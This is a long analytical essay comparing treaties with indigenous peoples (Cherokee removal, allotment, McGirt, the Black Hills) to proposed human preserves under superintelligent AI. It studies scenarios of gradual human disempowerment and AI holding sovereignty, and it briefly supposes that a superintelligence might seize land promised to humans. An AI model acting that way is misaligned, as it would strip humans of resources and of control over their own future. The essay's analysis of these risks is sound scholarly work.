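# Treaty-Protected Indigenous Peoples and Reserved Lands as Precedents for Protected Human Domains under AI

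## The promise to be tested, and what would count as keeping it

A protected human domain is territory, property or a set of decisions reserved to humans in a world where AI systems hold most of the power. Some writers on advanced AI expect such a domain to exist and others propose building one, but there are none yet to study. There is, however, a long record of comparable promises between unequal human societies. States have signed treaties that left land to Native American nations, marked out indigenous territories in Brazil, and given small language minorities in Europe their own parliaments. Some of these promises have lasted a century, while others failed within ten years. The peoples on the weaker side are living political communities with their own governments and aims, and many are still litigating or negotiating over what they were promised.

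### What the proposals promise

The forum essay *Sanctuary for Humans* makes the simplest proposal, which is to close off the Earth, or the solar system, and reserve it for humans alone, forever. Its reason is that people who fear replacement will reason badly about what to do with the rest of the universe, and a secure home would remove most of that fear. This would set aside one star system out of perhaps a septillion (a one followed by 24 zeros).

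In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much more detailed picture in *AI 2040*. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. By 2036 "Historic & Nature Preserves" cover 99% of the world, and robot industry and new residential towers occupy the rest, according to the passage that *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* reproduces.

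The physicist Max Tegmark relied on law instead of territory. His 2017 book *Life 3.0* sets out twelve possible futures. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises one of them, "libertarian utopia", as a world where humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds copied into computers) and superintelligences live together in peace thanks to property rights. In another, "zookeeper", an omnipotent AI keeps some humans alive, and they feel like zoo animals.

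Other recent work makes related arguments about property. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for keeping liberal institutions through radical change and uses Marx as a warning. Marx saw falling wages and concentrated capital, predicted a crisis and called for a break with capitalism. In its account, property rights, freedom of contract and democratic government instead led the industrial countries to higher wages and more widely spread power. The epilogue of *AI 2040* extends ownership to space, with permanent, tradable claims to galaxies alongside a set of universal rights. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to the permanence of these claims, while *On owning galaxies* is part of a more basic dispute over whether today's property claims would survive superintelligence.

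Each of these would be a guarantee, meaning a binding promise by a stronger party to leave a weaker people certain land, powers or rights. A guarantee needs a guarantor who can make the stronger party keep the promise. That can be a court, another state, an international body, or the weaker people itself. The proposals describe the land and the rights in far more detail than the guarantor. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* questions the preserves on this point, asking who would set them aside, for whom and by what means, and what would happen to residents who want to stay where they are. It suggests that if conservation is left to the market, the wealthiest communities will end up with it.

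### Losing power without a fight

A guarantor matters most when the weaker side declines slowly, because there is then no single moment when everyone can see that the promise needs defending. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a decline, in which humans lose influence step by step as economies, states and cultures stop needing them. No AI has to seize power or even want it. Eventually humans can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any way that matters, and may struggle to feed themselves.

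Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they falter if they neglect the people who supply it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because we have never seen it absent. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that gave them influence as consumers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Firms that insist on human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, and the winners can spend their money on changing the law and public opinion, which might otherwise restrain them.

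Under relative disempowerment, the milder form, humans stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, the severe form, they cannot meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. A protected human domain is in effect an offer to accept the first in return for safety from the second. *AI 2040* describes a somewhat similar arrangement, in which a "citizen's dividend" supports people once AI can do most white-collar work. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an account by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. People would be very wealthy, but they would depend on somebody continuing to pay the dividend.

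Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property and revoked rights many times, but reply that every such state still depended on human beings, which limited how badly it could treat them. This holds for humanity as a whole but much less well for particular peoples, since a settler state often wanted an indigenous people's land and had little use for their labour. That difference is the best reason to study the indigenous record here rather than, say, the history of factory workers. It also weakens the Marx analogy in *Liberalism Forever*, because the factories of Marx's day needed workers.

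*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two of the best-known accounts of gradual human disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that such accounts assume technology advances without interruption while humans lose power little by little. If progress stalls, or brings shocks that prompt people to act, power need not keep shifting away from humans.

### The commitment problem

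Suppose humans foresaw the decline and struck a bargain while they still had something to bargain with. They would face what political scientists call the commitment problem. A party that will be stronger later cannot make a believable promise now, because nothing will stop it from breaking the promise once it is stronger.

In an example with invented numbers, a people and a state contest a valley. The state proposes a treaty under which the people gives up most of the valley now and keeps the rest, which yields it 10 units a year, or 100 over ten years. Signing looks better than fighting now, while the people is still fairly strong, because fighting would leave it with an expected 60 units over the same period.

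For the state, by contrast, the reserved land is worth 20 units in the first year. Seizing it would take soldiers and harm the state's trade and reputation, for a total loss of 50 units. The land's value to the state rises by 10 units each year as roads and settlers come closer.

| Year | Worth of the reserved land to the state | Cost of seizing it | State's gain from breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
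| 1 | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| 2 | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| 10 | 110 | 50 | +60 |

The state would keep its word for four years and break it in the fifth, and the people can foresee this on the day of signing. It expects 10 units a year for four years, or 40 in total, which is less than the 60 it can get by fighting, so it fights. Both sides end up worse off than under a treaty that held, since the state would also have preferred to get most of the valley without a war. This happens even if the state's negotiators are sincere, because whoever holds their offices in year five would break the treaty.

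If fighting would bring the people only 30, they will sign even though they expect betrayal, because 40 is better than 30. So a signature on a treaty is weak evidence that the signers believed the promise, and even weaker evidence that they thought it fair.

A guarantor changes the third column. If an outside power can add 70 to the cost of a breach, seizure costs 120 while the land is worth 110 in year ten, so the promise holds for the whole decade. By year twelve the land is worth 130, and the stronger party again gains by breaking the promise. A fixed penalty therefore only delays the breach. For the promise to be permanent, the penalty has to grow along with the gain from breaking it, and the stronger party must have no means of removing the guarantor.

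Gradual disempowerment also affects the same column, by lowering the 50. Part of the 50 comes from the work, taxes and votes a state loses when it mistreats people, so the 50 falls as the state needs these less.

The example also weakens the argument that a promise is safe because the reserved share is tiny compared with everything the stronger party has. The state in the example compares 60 with 50, and its total wealth doesn't affect that comparison. One star system in a septillion is a negligible sacrifice, but if a superintelligence would lose next to nothing by taking it, a negligible gain would be enough reason to do so. *Sanctuary for Humans* partly answers this by assuming that AI is safe and that humans still decide the future, so the promise would come from humans. The size of the gain is also uncertain. One commenter on *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* expects early superintelligence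 to need at most 1% of the planet's surface, which would leave it little reason to want the rest. Whether an AI system would weigh promises this way at all is a separate question.

### How much power a promise leaves

Legal texts often make small powers sound large, so it helps to compare how the main arrangements would handle the same decision, whether a company may dig a mine on a people's land.

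Sovereignty is final legal authority. A sovereign people decides about the mine, and nobody can lawfully overrule it. Autonomy is the power of a people or territory to make binding law on listed subjects without being a sovereign state. An autonomous people decides about the mine if mining is on the list, so its power depends heavily on who can change the list. A veto is narrower, because it lets a people stop the mine but not write its own mining law. Consultation is a duty to hear a people before deciding, but the state still decides and may approve the mine over the people's objections. Free, prior and informed consent is the standard under which a people agrees to a measure before it begins. Whether this standard amounts to a veto is disputed.

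In *AI 2040*, as *Introducing Plan A* explains it, humans hand the "sovereignty layer" of government to AI systems around 2040 and keep the "policy layer". A president still makes the everyday decisions, but if somebody attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch, an AI controls the missiles and refuses. In legal terms, this is human autonomy under AI sovereignty. Before the handover, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and industrial zones, and each acts as a guarantor against the other. Afterwards, the AIs are both the stronger party and the guarantor. Alexander is confident in this arrangement because he expects the AIs to be fully aligned by then, meaning they will reliably want what humans intended them to want. Most indigenous peoples have similarly had to rely on the good intentions of the state above them.

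A reservation is land kept by or set aside for an indigenous people inside a state, usually under that state's ultimate authority. Trust assets are land and money that a state holds and manages on the people's behalf, so the state is both the manager and a neighbour with its own interests. Extinguishment is the permanent legal ending of an indigenous people's rights in land. Few indigenous peoples have a kin-state, a neighbouring state that shares a minority's language or nationality and speaks for it abroad.

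### Four fates and four questions

A promise can remain law long after it has stopped having any effect, so a guarantee has to be judged by what the protected people actually have. It counts as kept if they still have the land, powers or rights that the stronger party promised, can use them in practice, and freely agreed to any changes. The terms can be renegotiated without breaking the promise, and renegotiation sometimes leaves the weaker side with more.

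Open repeal ends a guarantee by an explicit legal act. It is at least visible, because there is a dated vote or decree and opponents know what they have to reverse. Erosion removes a guarantee's substance while leaving it in force on paper. A government can leave a boundary unmarked, underfund an office, or permit one exception after another, and every step may be lawful. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* gives an example from outside indigenous history. After the Soviet collapse, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies, although nobody had cancelled any rights. The essay proposes making claims in space impossible to sell, pledge or lease for long terms. That closes one route to erosion, but it leaves people with property they cannot borrow against.

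The remaining fate is late compensation, where the state breaks the guarantee and pays for it years or generations later. If the state in the example takes the land in year five and pays its year-five value in year fifty, it pays 60 units for land by then worth 510. The payment may matter a great deal to the people who receive it, but the prospect of it would hardly have deterred the state in year five. A single guarantee can also meet more than one fate, such as erosion followed by repeal and then late compensation.

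Four questions apply to every case:

1. What exactly did the stronger side promise?
2. Who was the guarantor?
3. What did the stronger side gain by breaking the promise?
4. What could the weaker side do in return?

If the commitment problem explains whether these promises are kept, guarantees should fail soon after the land becomes valuable, particularly where the state is its own guarantor. They should last where an outsider can punish a breach or where there is little worth taking. The explanation would be weakened by a promise that held for generations despite strong temptation and no one able to enforce it, or by one that a state broke for no gain.

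The cases vary in outcome because a list of failures alone could not show any of this. The United States treaties of the nineteenth century are the plainest failures. Canada's modern land claims agreements, the Sámi parliaments of the Nordic countries and Greenland's self-government are partial successes of different kinds. Australia and New Zealand make a useful comparison because Britain signed a treaty in New Zealand but not in Australia. The two long-lived successes are Åland, a Swedish-speaking island group in Finland, and South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking province of Italy. Their inhabitants are national minorities, not indigenous peoples, and both have a kin-state, so their success may not transfer.

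Any selection of guarantees is biased towards peoples who survived until the stronger side found them worth bargaining with. Peoples destroyed by epidemics, massacres or forced labour before any treaty do not appear on a list of promises. A success rate calculated from such a list therefore overstates how well weaker peoples fare when a much stronger society arrives.

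## United States treaties: how guaranteed land was lost while the treaties stayed in force

The Cherokee Nation had treaties that guaranteed its land, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in its favour. Within seven years soldiers had driven most of its people west of the Mississippi. The nation now has more than 450,000 citizens and is still asking Congress to carry out a clause of the treaty under which the government removed its people.

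### The Cherokee guarantee and who stood behind it

The Treaty of Hopewell (1785) drew a boundary around Cherokee hunting grounds. Americans who settled inside it and refused to leave lost U.S. protection, and the Cherokee could punish them as they pleased. In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States "solemnly" guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not ceded.

The government could not keep its own citizens off treaty land. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that General Josiah Harmar's troops evicted settlers in the 1780s, but more kept coming. By 1786 the Cherokee had joined the Haudenosaunee, the Shawnee and others in a formal alliance, the United Indian Nations.

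In 1802 Georgia gave up its western claims, and in return the federal government promised to buy out Indian title inside the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. The United States could hardly keep this promise while also honoring the Treaty of Holston.

In a private letter, *To Governor William H. Harrison Washington, February 27, 1803*, President Thomas Jefferson explained to the governor of Indiana Territory how such buying would work. Game was growing scarce, so Jefferson wanted the tribes to farm, expecting that they would then find their forests useless and sell them piece by piece. To speed this up, government trading houses would sell at cost, which private traders could not afford to do. Jefferson would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts there, because those who could not pay were willing to give up land instead. American settlements would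 gradually surround each tribe until its members became citizens or moved across the Mississippi. A tribe that fought would lose its whole country. Jefferson presumed the tribes could see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them", and warned Harrison that they must not learn of the letter. Two years later the Choctaw ceded land, largely to pay $48,000 they owed to traders.

The same letter shows how much the prospect of outside protection mattered. France was about to take over New Orleans, and Jefferson expected tribes that hoped for French protection to "stiffen" against selling, so he told Harrison to buy land at once. That spring the United States bought Louisiana from France, which ended the prospect of French protection.

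In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court refused to recognise private purchases of land from tribes, which left the United States as the only lawful buyer. Tribes kept a right to occupy their land and, in principle, to refuse to sell it. In *Dispossession*, Munshi (2022) reads the opinion as a display of judicious resignation that helped white Americans accept the taking of Native land.

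Indians had farmed for centuries, as Foner (2006) points out in *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, but Jefferson's plan treated them as wandering hunters who had to be taught to farm. By the late 1820s the Cherokee also had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper in their own script, and their council refused to sell any more land.

### A judgment without an enforcer

Georgia had long wanted the Cherokee land within its borders for cotton and settlers, and wanted it even more after prospectors found gold there around 1828. The state soon declared its own laws in force on that land. President Andrew Jackson told the Cherokee that he had no power to protect them against a state. The federal government withdrew its protection while the Treaty of Holston, in which it had guaranteed Cherokee land, remained law.

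Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. On paper, removal was voluntary. The act let the president exchange land in the west for tribes' land in the east, and it stated that nothing in it authorised the violation of existing treaties.

When the Cherokee sued Georgia in the Supreme Court, the Court ruled in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831) that tribes were "domestic dependent nations" and could not sue there directly as foreign states. Georgia then sentenced the missionary Samuel Worcester to four years' hard labour for living in Cherokee country without a state licence, which led to a case the Court could hear. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) it ruled that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

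Georgia kept Worcester in prison after the ruling. Jackson probably never made his famous retort that Chief Justice John Marshall could enforce his own decision, since Horace Greeley first printed it in 1864. Jackson did not need to defy the Court, because the judgment only ordered a prisoner's release, the Court could take no further step until its next term, and Worcester accepted a pardon in January 1833. Meanwhile, Georgia was giving away Cherokee farms by lottery.

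In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed the Treaty of New Echota, which exchanged all of the nation's eastern land for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. None of them had authority from the elected government. The signers' leaders thought the east was already lost and that holding out would only worsen the terms. Principal Chief John Ross sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names. The Senate ratified the treaty by 31 votes to 15, the minimum for the required two-thirds majority. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen rounded up the Cherokees who had stayed. Roughly 16,000 people went west, and perhaps 4,000 died, according to an estimate by Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor.

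Formally, the United States replaced the Holston guarantee with a new treaty stating that the Cherokee consented, and never repealed the guarantee itself.

In the Treaty of New Echota, the United States promised never to put the Cherokee's new land inside a state or territory without their consent. In 1905 the Cherokee and four neighbouring nations proposed a state of their own, Sequoyah. Congress ignored the proposal and in 1907 admitted their land as part of Oklahoma.

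The treaty also entitled the Cherokee to a delegate in the House of Representatives "whenever Congress shall make provision for the same". Congress has never done so. The Cherokee Nation named Kim Teehee as its delegate in 2019, and the House Rules Committee held a hearing in November 2022, but new Congresses opened in 2023 and 2025 without a Cherokee delegate. The delegate would probably have no vote on final passage of laws, like the delegates from Washington, D.C., and Guam. Opponents object that Cherokee citizens already vote for a representative, and two smaller Cherokee tribes dispute whether the seat would belong to the Cherokee Nation alone. The bigger obstacle is the treaty's wording, which sets no deadline and lets Congress decide when to fulfill the promise.

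### Allotment, and a power to override treaties

Until 1871 the government needed tribal signatures on its treaties, however it obtained them. That year Congress ended treaty-making, partly because the House resented paying for treaties that only the Senate approved. American Indian magazine's *1871* quotes the act's declaration that no tribe would "henceforth" count as an independent nation. Congress agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties already ratified. Negotiations with tribes continued, but Congress enacted the resulting agreements as ordinary statutes, which a later Congress could change.

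The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide a reservation's land among its members, with 160 acres for the head of a family and smaller plots for others. The government would hold each plot in trust for 25 years, then hand over full ownership. The government could also buy the remaining "surplus" land and open it to settlers. Supporters said that private farms would turn Indians into Americans, and the government was sending Indian children to boarding schools for the same purpose.

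By the usual figures, Indian land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, a loss of 90 million acres, or 65%. John Collier, the commissioner of Indian affairs, gave these figures to Congress while urging it to end allotment. About 60 million acres were lost as surplus land or in related cessions. Under a third of the loss, some 27 million acres, passed from individual owners through sales, debts and unpaid taxes once the trust protection ended. Collier added that over 20 million of the remaining acres were desert or close to it. Congress stopped allotment in 1934, and tribes have since recovered a little land. Riley (2023), in *Before Mine!*, puts their holdings in the lower 48 states at around 60 million acres.

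Some treaties included a safeguard against such losses. In the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, the United States agreed that no cession of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache reservation would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. Federal commissioners sought a sale in 1892 but collected too few signatures, and some signers said the commissioners had obtained theirs through mistranslation. Congress approved the sale anyway in 1900, and Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop it.

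The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), holding that Congress had full power over tribal affairs and could override a treaty by passing a later law. The justices presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and declined to examine its motives. The consent clause therefore protected the Kiowa only for as long as Congress wanted it to. Courts have since softened the ruling. Congress can still break a treaty, but it must clearly show that it means to, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld payment for the Black Hills.

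### The trustee's accounts

Allotment also made the government a trustee for hundreds of thousands of people. The government leased their plots for grazing, timber and oil, and collected rent that it owed to them. When an owner died, the heirs inherited shares in the whole plot rather than separate pieces of it. If every owner left four heirs, a 160-acre plot would have 64 owners after three generations, each with the equivalent of 2.5 acres. No owner could easily use the land, and the accounts became very hard to keep properly.

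The government lost or destroyed records of the money it held in trust and could not say how much it held for whom. Elouise Cobell, a banker and citizen of the Blackfeet Nation, sued in 1996 to make it account for the money, and a federal judge found in 1999 that it had breached its duties as trustee. Nobody could calculate the debt from the surviving records. The plaintiffs argued for $47 billion. In 2008 another judge awarded $456 million, and an appeals court overturned that award the next year.

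The parties settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, and Congress approved the deal in 2010. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, starting at $1,000 each, with more by formula. Cobell died in 2011, before the first payments went out. Another $1.9 billion was for buying fractional shares from willing owners and returning them to tribes. By 2022, these purchases had brought the equivalent of nearly 3 million acres under tribal control.

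### McGirt: a boundary nobody repealed

In July 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that land in Oklahoma that the United States had promised to the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in the 1830s was still a reservation. Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, of sex crimes committed there. McGirt argued that only federal or tribal courts could try him because the crimes took place on reservation land.

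Oklahoma argued that allotment, statehood and a hundred years of state government had ended the reservation. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that only Congress can abolish a reservation, and that it has to do so clearly. Congress had broken up the land and weakened the tribe's government, but it had never abolished the reservation. Oklahoma's criminal appeals court extended the reasoning to the Cherokee and other nations, and Indian country came to cover about 43% of the state.

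*McGirt* is an exception to most cases. The guarantee had eroded to almost nothing, but because Congress had never formally repealed it, the Court could still restore part of it. Tribes gained criminal jurisdiction but no property, and no landowner in Tulsa lost a house. Congress could also still abolish the reservations by statute at any time, since *McGirt* left *Lone Wolf* untouched.

The Court's protection also proved changeable. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of the five, died that September, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Court ruled, again by five to four, that states, as well as the federal government, could prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Indian country was part of the surrounding state and that the Court had long ago abandoned *Worcester*'s separation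 of the two. Gorsuch, now in dissent, accused the majority of failing to honour promises that the Court had kept in 1832.

Later disputes have concerned city prosecutions and state taxes. In June 2025 Tulsa settled a lawsuit by agreeing to leave criminal cases against Native defendants on the Muscogee reservation to tribal and federal authorities. A month later the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled that the state could tax the income of Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who lives and works on her nation's reservation, and declined to extend *McGirt* beyond criminal law.

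### "Raid or Trade?"

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) offers an economic explanation for why the United States bought land in some periods and fought for it in others. It compares the choice to deciding whether to settle a lawsuit or go to trial. Both sides prefer a deal when fighting would leave them worse off in total.

Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, restates the rule in words for two groups, A and B, where A wants land that B holds. In symbols it becomes:

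Surplus from a deal = (F_A + F_B) − (N_A + N_B) − G_A + L_B

F is what each side expects fighting to cost it, and N is the cost of negotiating. G_A is the value of the land that A expects to win by fighting, and L_B is the value that B expects to lose. A positive surplus means that some deal would suit both sides. (Benson's verbal definition adds G_A, but his account of how the surplus changes requires subtracting it.)

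Suppose settlers want a tract worth 100 to either side. The settlers think they have an 80% chance of winning a war, so G_A is 80. The tribe thinks the settlers have a 70% chance, so L_B is 70. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Settlers fight for themselves | Taxpayers fund an army | Army, and unclear land rights | Settlers fight, tribe weakened by hunger and disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
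| Cost of fighting, settlers + tribe | 30 + 20 | 5 + 20 | 5 + 20 | 30 + 35 |
| Cost of negotiating, settlers + tribe | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 | 10 + 10 | 5 + 5 |
| Surplus from a deal | 30 | 5 | −5 | 45 |
| Prices both would accept for the tract | 15 to 45 | 15 to 20 | none | 0 to 45 |

In the first column, fighting is worth 80 − 30 = 50 to the settlers, so after negotiating costs they will pay up to 45 for the tract. The tribe expects fighting to leave it 90 worse off, so it will sell for as little as 15. If other people fund the army, the settlers' top offer falls to 20. If it also becomes harder to establish who can sell the land, no price is acceptable to both sides, and they fight.

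Anderson and McChesney used both changes to explain the historical record. According to International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a short summary of their article, treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, that battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and that battles soared after the Civil War while treaties ceased. Anderson and McChesney gave the most weight to the standing army, because it let settlers pass the cost of war to taxpayers and created officers whose careers depended on fighting. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* adds that they thought land rights were clearer among eastern farming tribes than among the Plains peoples who followed the bison.

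The pattern is suggestive, but the counts of treaties and battles can both mislead. Treaties fell to zero after 1871 because Congress had ended treaty-making, but ABC-CLIO, a reference publisher, lists 97 further agreements between 1870 and 1904. The battle count may leave out some of the fighting. Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, puts the Army's battles and skirmishes at more than fifteen hundred by the end of the century, and notes untold numbers of other fights involving volunteers and state units. A tally that relied on Army records would understate the fighting in the years when militias fought.

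The standing-army explanation also has a timing problem. Reason's account dates the army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative dates its rise to the years after the Civil War. The Army shrank after 1867, according to *Winning the West*, an official U.S. Army history. That history instead emphasizes that earlier in the century tribes could retreat, or be pushed, onto land that Americans did not yet want, and that little of this land was left by 1865.

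The last column of my table suggests a deeper objection to the formula. Hunger and disease raise the surplus from a deal, so the formula predicts more peace, at prices that may fall to nothing. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (2020) models this as a game. Settlers first choose a level of violence, which includes threats and disruptive settlement as well as killing. The Indigenous people choose how much to resist, the settlers offer a price, and refusal means war. In the solution, the settlers use violence early to pay less later. The more a people depends on the settler economy, the more likely it is to sell, which is roughly the effect Jefferson expected debt to have. Wood's *The elasticity of force* (1992) tested a related idea on the treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to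 push prices down.

A count of battles and treaties classifies Cherokee removal, one of the most violent episodes in the record, as trade, because New Echota counts as a treaty and the army's round-up of 1838 does not count as a battle. The formula also leaves out the commitment problem. It can explain why the United States preferred a treaty to a war in 1791, but it assumes that a deal will hold once made.

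### What the numbers can show

Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, digitised and compared almost 600 treaties and agreements signed between the Revolutionary War and the early twentieth century. A program measured how similar each pair was by the short strings of letters they shared, then placed all of them on the single scale that best captured their differences. Word use suggested that the scale ran from mild terms to harsh ones. Terms became harsher over the nineteenth century, and Spirling found that the growing economic and military power of the United States explained this, while Congress's decision to end treaty making in 1871 made little difference. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, a summary for general readers, places the power gap in the 1820s, well before that decision.

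That fits the commitment problem well, since the legal form changed little after the balance of power shifted. But the method uses only what the parties wrote down, so it can't show whether the signers represented their nation or whether the money ever arrived.

In a 2021 article in *Science*, Justin Farrell and colleagues used tribal archives, treaties, maps and federal records to compare the historical territories of Native peoples in the contiguous United States with their land today. Total tribal land had fallen by 98.9% if land shared by several peoples is counted once for each of them, and by 93.9% if it is counted only once. About 42% of the historical tribes had no recognised land left, and the rest held on average 2.6% of their former area. Historical boundaries are rough, and records are missing for many peoples. The totals also combine losses from purchase, war, fraud and allotment,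 so they do not show which promises failed.

The sums paid for Indian land are no better a guide to whether it was freely sold. By the twentieth century the United States had paid about $800 million for it, according to Anderson and McChesney, and the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* repeats their figure as evidence of trade. The historian Robert Lee included later court settlements and reached $2.6 billion for Native title in the Louisiana Purchase alone. But prices normally come from markets, and federal law prevented a real market in Indian title, as the history blog Process History points out.

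There is no agreed list of treaties from which to count how many the United States broke, though "all of them" is a common answer. ABC-CLIO counts 374 ratified treaties, American Indian magazine counts about 368, and Spirling's larger set includes later agreements. The Fort Laramie treaty of 1851 shows why the totals differ. The Senate amended it, and according to a note in the official statutes, reproduced by the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, not all the tribes had accepted the changes, although Congress was already paying money under the treaty.

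Counting breaches would be harder still, because one treaty might contain a boundary, an annuity, a school and a promise to keep settlers out, and the government might honour the annuity while ignoring the boundary. Later treaties replaced earlier ones, sometimes with real consent and sometimes without it, as at New Echota. After *Lone Wolf*, an act of Congress that contradicted a treaty was lawful, so a strictly legal count would miss some of the largest losses. Following individual promises is more informative than counting breaches.

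| Promise | Made | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cherokee keep all unceded land (Holston) | 1791 | Lost after 44 years, through a treaty the elected government rejected |
| No state or territory over the new Cherokee land without consent (New Echota) | 1835 | Lost after 72 years, when Oklahoma became a state |
| Cherokee delegate in the House (New Echota) | 1835 | Never carried out or repealed |
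| No Kiowa, Comanche and Apache cession without three-quarters of adult men (Medicine Lodge) | 1867 | Overridden by statute after 33 years |
| Muscogee reservation boundaries | 1833, reduced in 1866 | Ignored for about a century, then upheld in 2020 for criminal law |

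## When valuable resources are found on reserved land: the Black Hills, Osage oil and Oak Flat

In the invented valley example, the land's value to the state rose by 10 units a year. A mineral discovery can raise it far more in a single summer, after both sides have agreed on the terms of the promise. The Black Hills of South Dakota are the best-documented case, because the Sioux spent 57 years in court over them.

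### From Fort Laramie to the 1877 Act

The Sioux, or Oceti Sakowin, negotiated the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868 from a position of strength, having just fought a war under Red Cloud to keep settlers off their land. The treaty set apart the Great Sioux Reservation, about half of what is now South Dakota, for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". The United States agreed to keep unauthorised people out, and no later cession of reservation land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In return, the Sioux gave up their right to live elsewhere and stopped opposing railroads outside the reservation. The Supreme Court recounts this history in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980).

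Prospectors had speculated about gold in the Black Hills since the 1830s, but nobody had confirmed it. In 1874 George Custer led an Army expedition through the hills, and the newspaper correspondents who went along helped start a gold rush. General Philip Sheridan ordered troops to turn prospectors back by force. He also said he would gladly support settlement if Congress ended the treaty rights, and local newspapers printed his instructions.

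In 1875 a federal commission offered the Sioux either $6 million for the hills or $400,000 a year in rent. Sioux leaders knew about the gold and refused to sell for less than $70 million. In November President Ulysses Grant decided that the Army would stop resisting the miners. Sheridan's letters show that officers were to carry out the decision "quietly" and keep it confidential. The treaty remained law, but the federal government, its only enforcer, had stopped enforcing it, just as it had stopped protecting the Cherokee under Jackson.

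That December the government ordered Sioux who were hunting off the reservation, as the treaty allowed, to return by the end of January or face the Army. Winter made this impossible. In the war that followed, the Sioux and their allies defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn, but the Army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, which left them dependent on government food. The treaty had promised rations for only four years, and Congress had kept paying for them after that term ended in 1872. In August 1876 Congress refused to pay for more unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills.

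A second commission arrived with a finished text and showed it only to chiefs and leading men. About 10% of the adult men signed. Congress enacted the "agreement" anyway in February 1877 and took more than 7 million acres. The government's offer had fallen from $6 million to food in eighteen months. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, in which settlers use force early to pay less later, fits this sequence better than the choice between war and purchase in *Raid or Trade?*.

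### How the court computed the award

The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special law in 1920. They filed their claim in 1923, lost in 1942, and lost again in 1954 before the new Indian Claims Commission, partly because their own lawyers had handled the case badly. The commission reopened the case and ruled for them in 1974. An appeals court then condemned the government's conduct but held that the 1942 loss barred any claim to interest. Congress lifted that bar in 1978, and the Supreme Court ruled for the Sioux in 1980 by eight votes to one.

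The government relied on *Lone Wolf*. The Court left Congress free to override treaties but no longer presumed that Congress had acted in good faith. If Congress tries in good faith to give a tribe the full value of its land, it only changes the form of the tribe's property. Otherwise it takes the property and owes compensation with interest. The government pointed out that it had spent at least $43 million on rations over some 75 years, but the Court replied that Congress in 1877 had never treated the rations as a fair price for the hills. Justice William Rehnquist, the lone dissenter, objected that Congress had in effect overturned a court's final judgment.

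The arithmetic was simple:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market value of the Black Hills in 1877 | $17.1 million |
| Interest at 5% a year | $855,000 a year |
| Interest over about 103 years | $88 million |
| Total | about $105 million |

Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* describes this interest as compound, but the $88 million figure reflects simple interest. With annual compounding, the total would have been about $2.6 billion, some 25 times as much. The method also leaves out the value of what miners later dug up. The Homestake mine alone produced about 40 million ounces of gold before it closed in 2002. Even at the nineteenth-century price of $20.67 an ounce, that gold would be worth over $800 million before costs. As in the valley example, payment on these terms would hardly have deterred a breach.

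The treaty still mattered because, according to the opinion, the United States owes no constitutional compensation when it takes Indian land whose title it never recognised. Without the Fort Laramie treaty, the Sioux might have received no interest, which made up five-sixths of the award.

### Why the Sioux refuse the money

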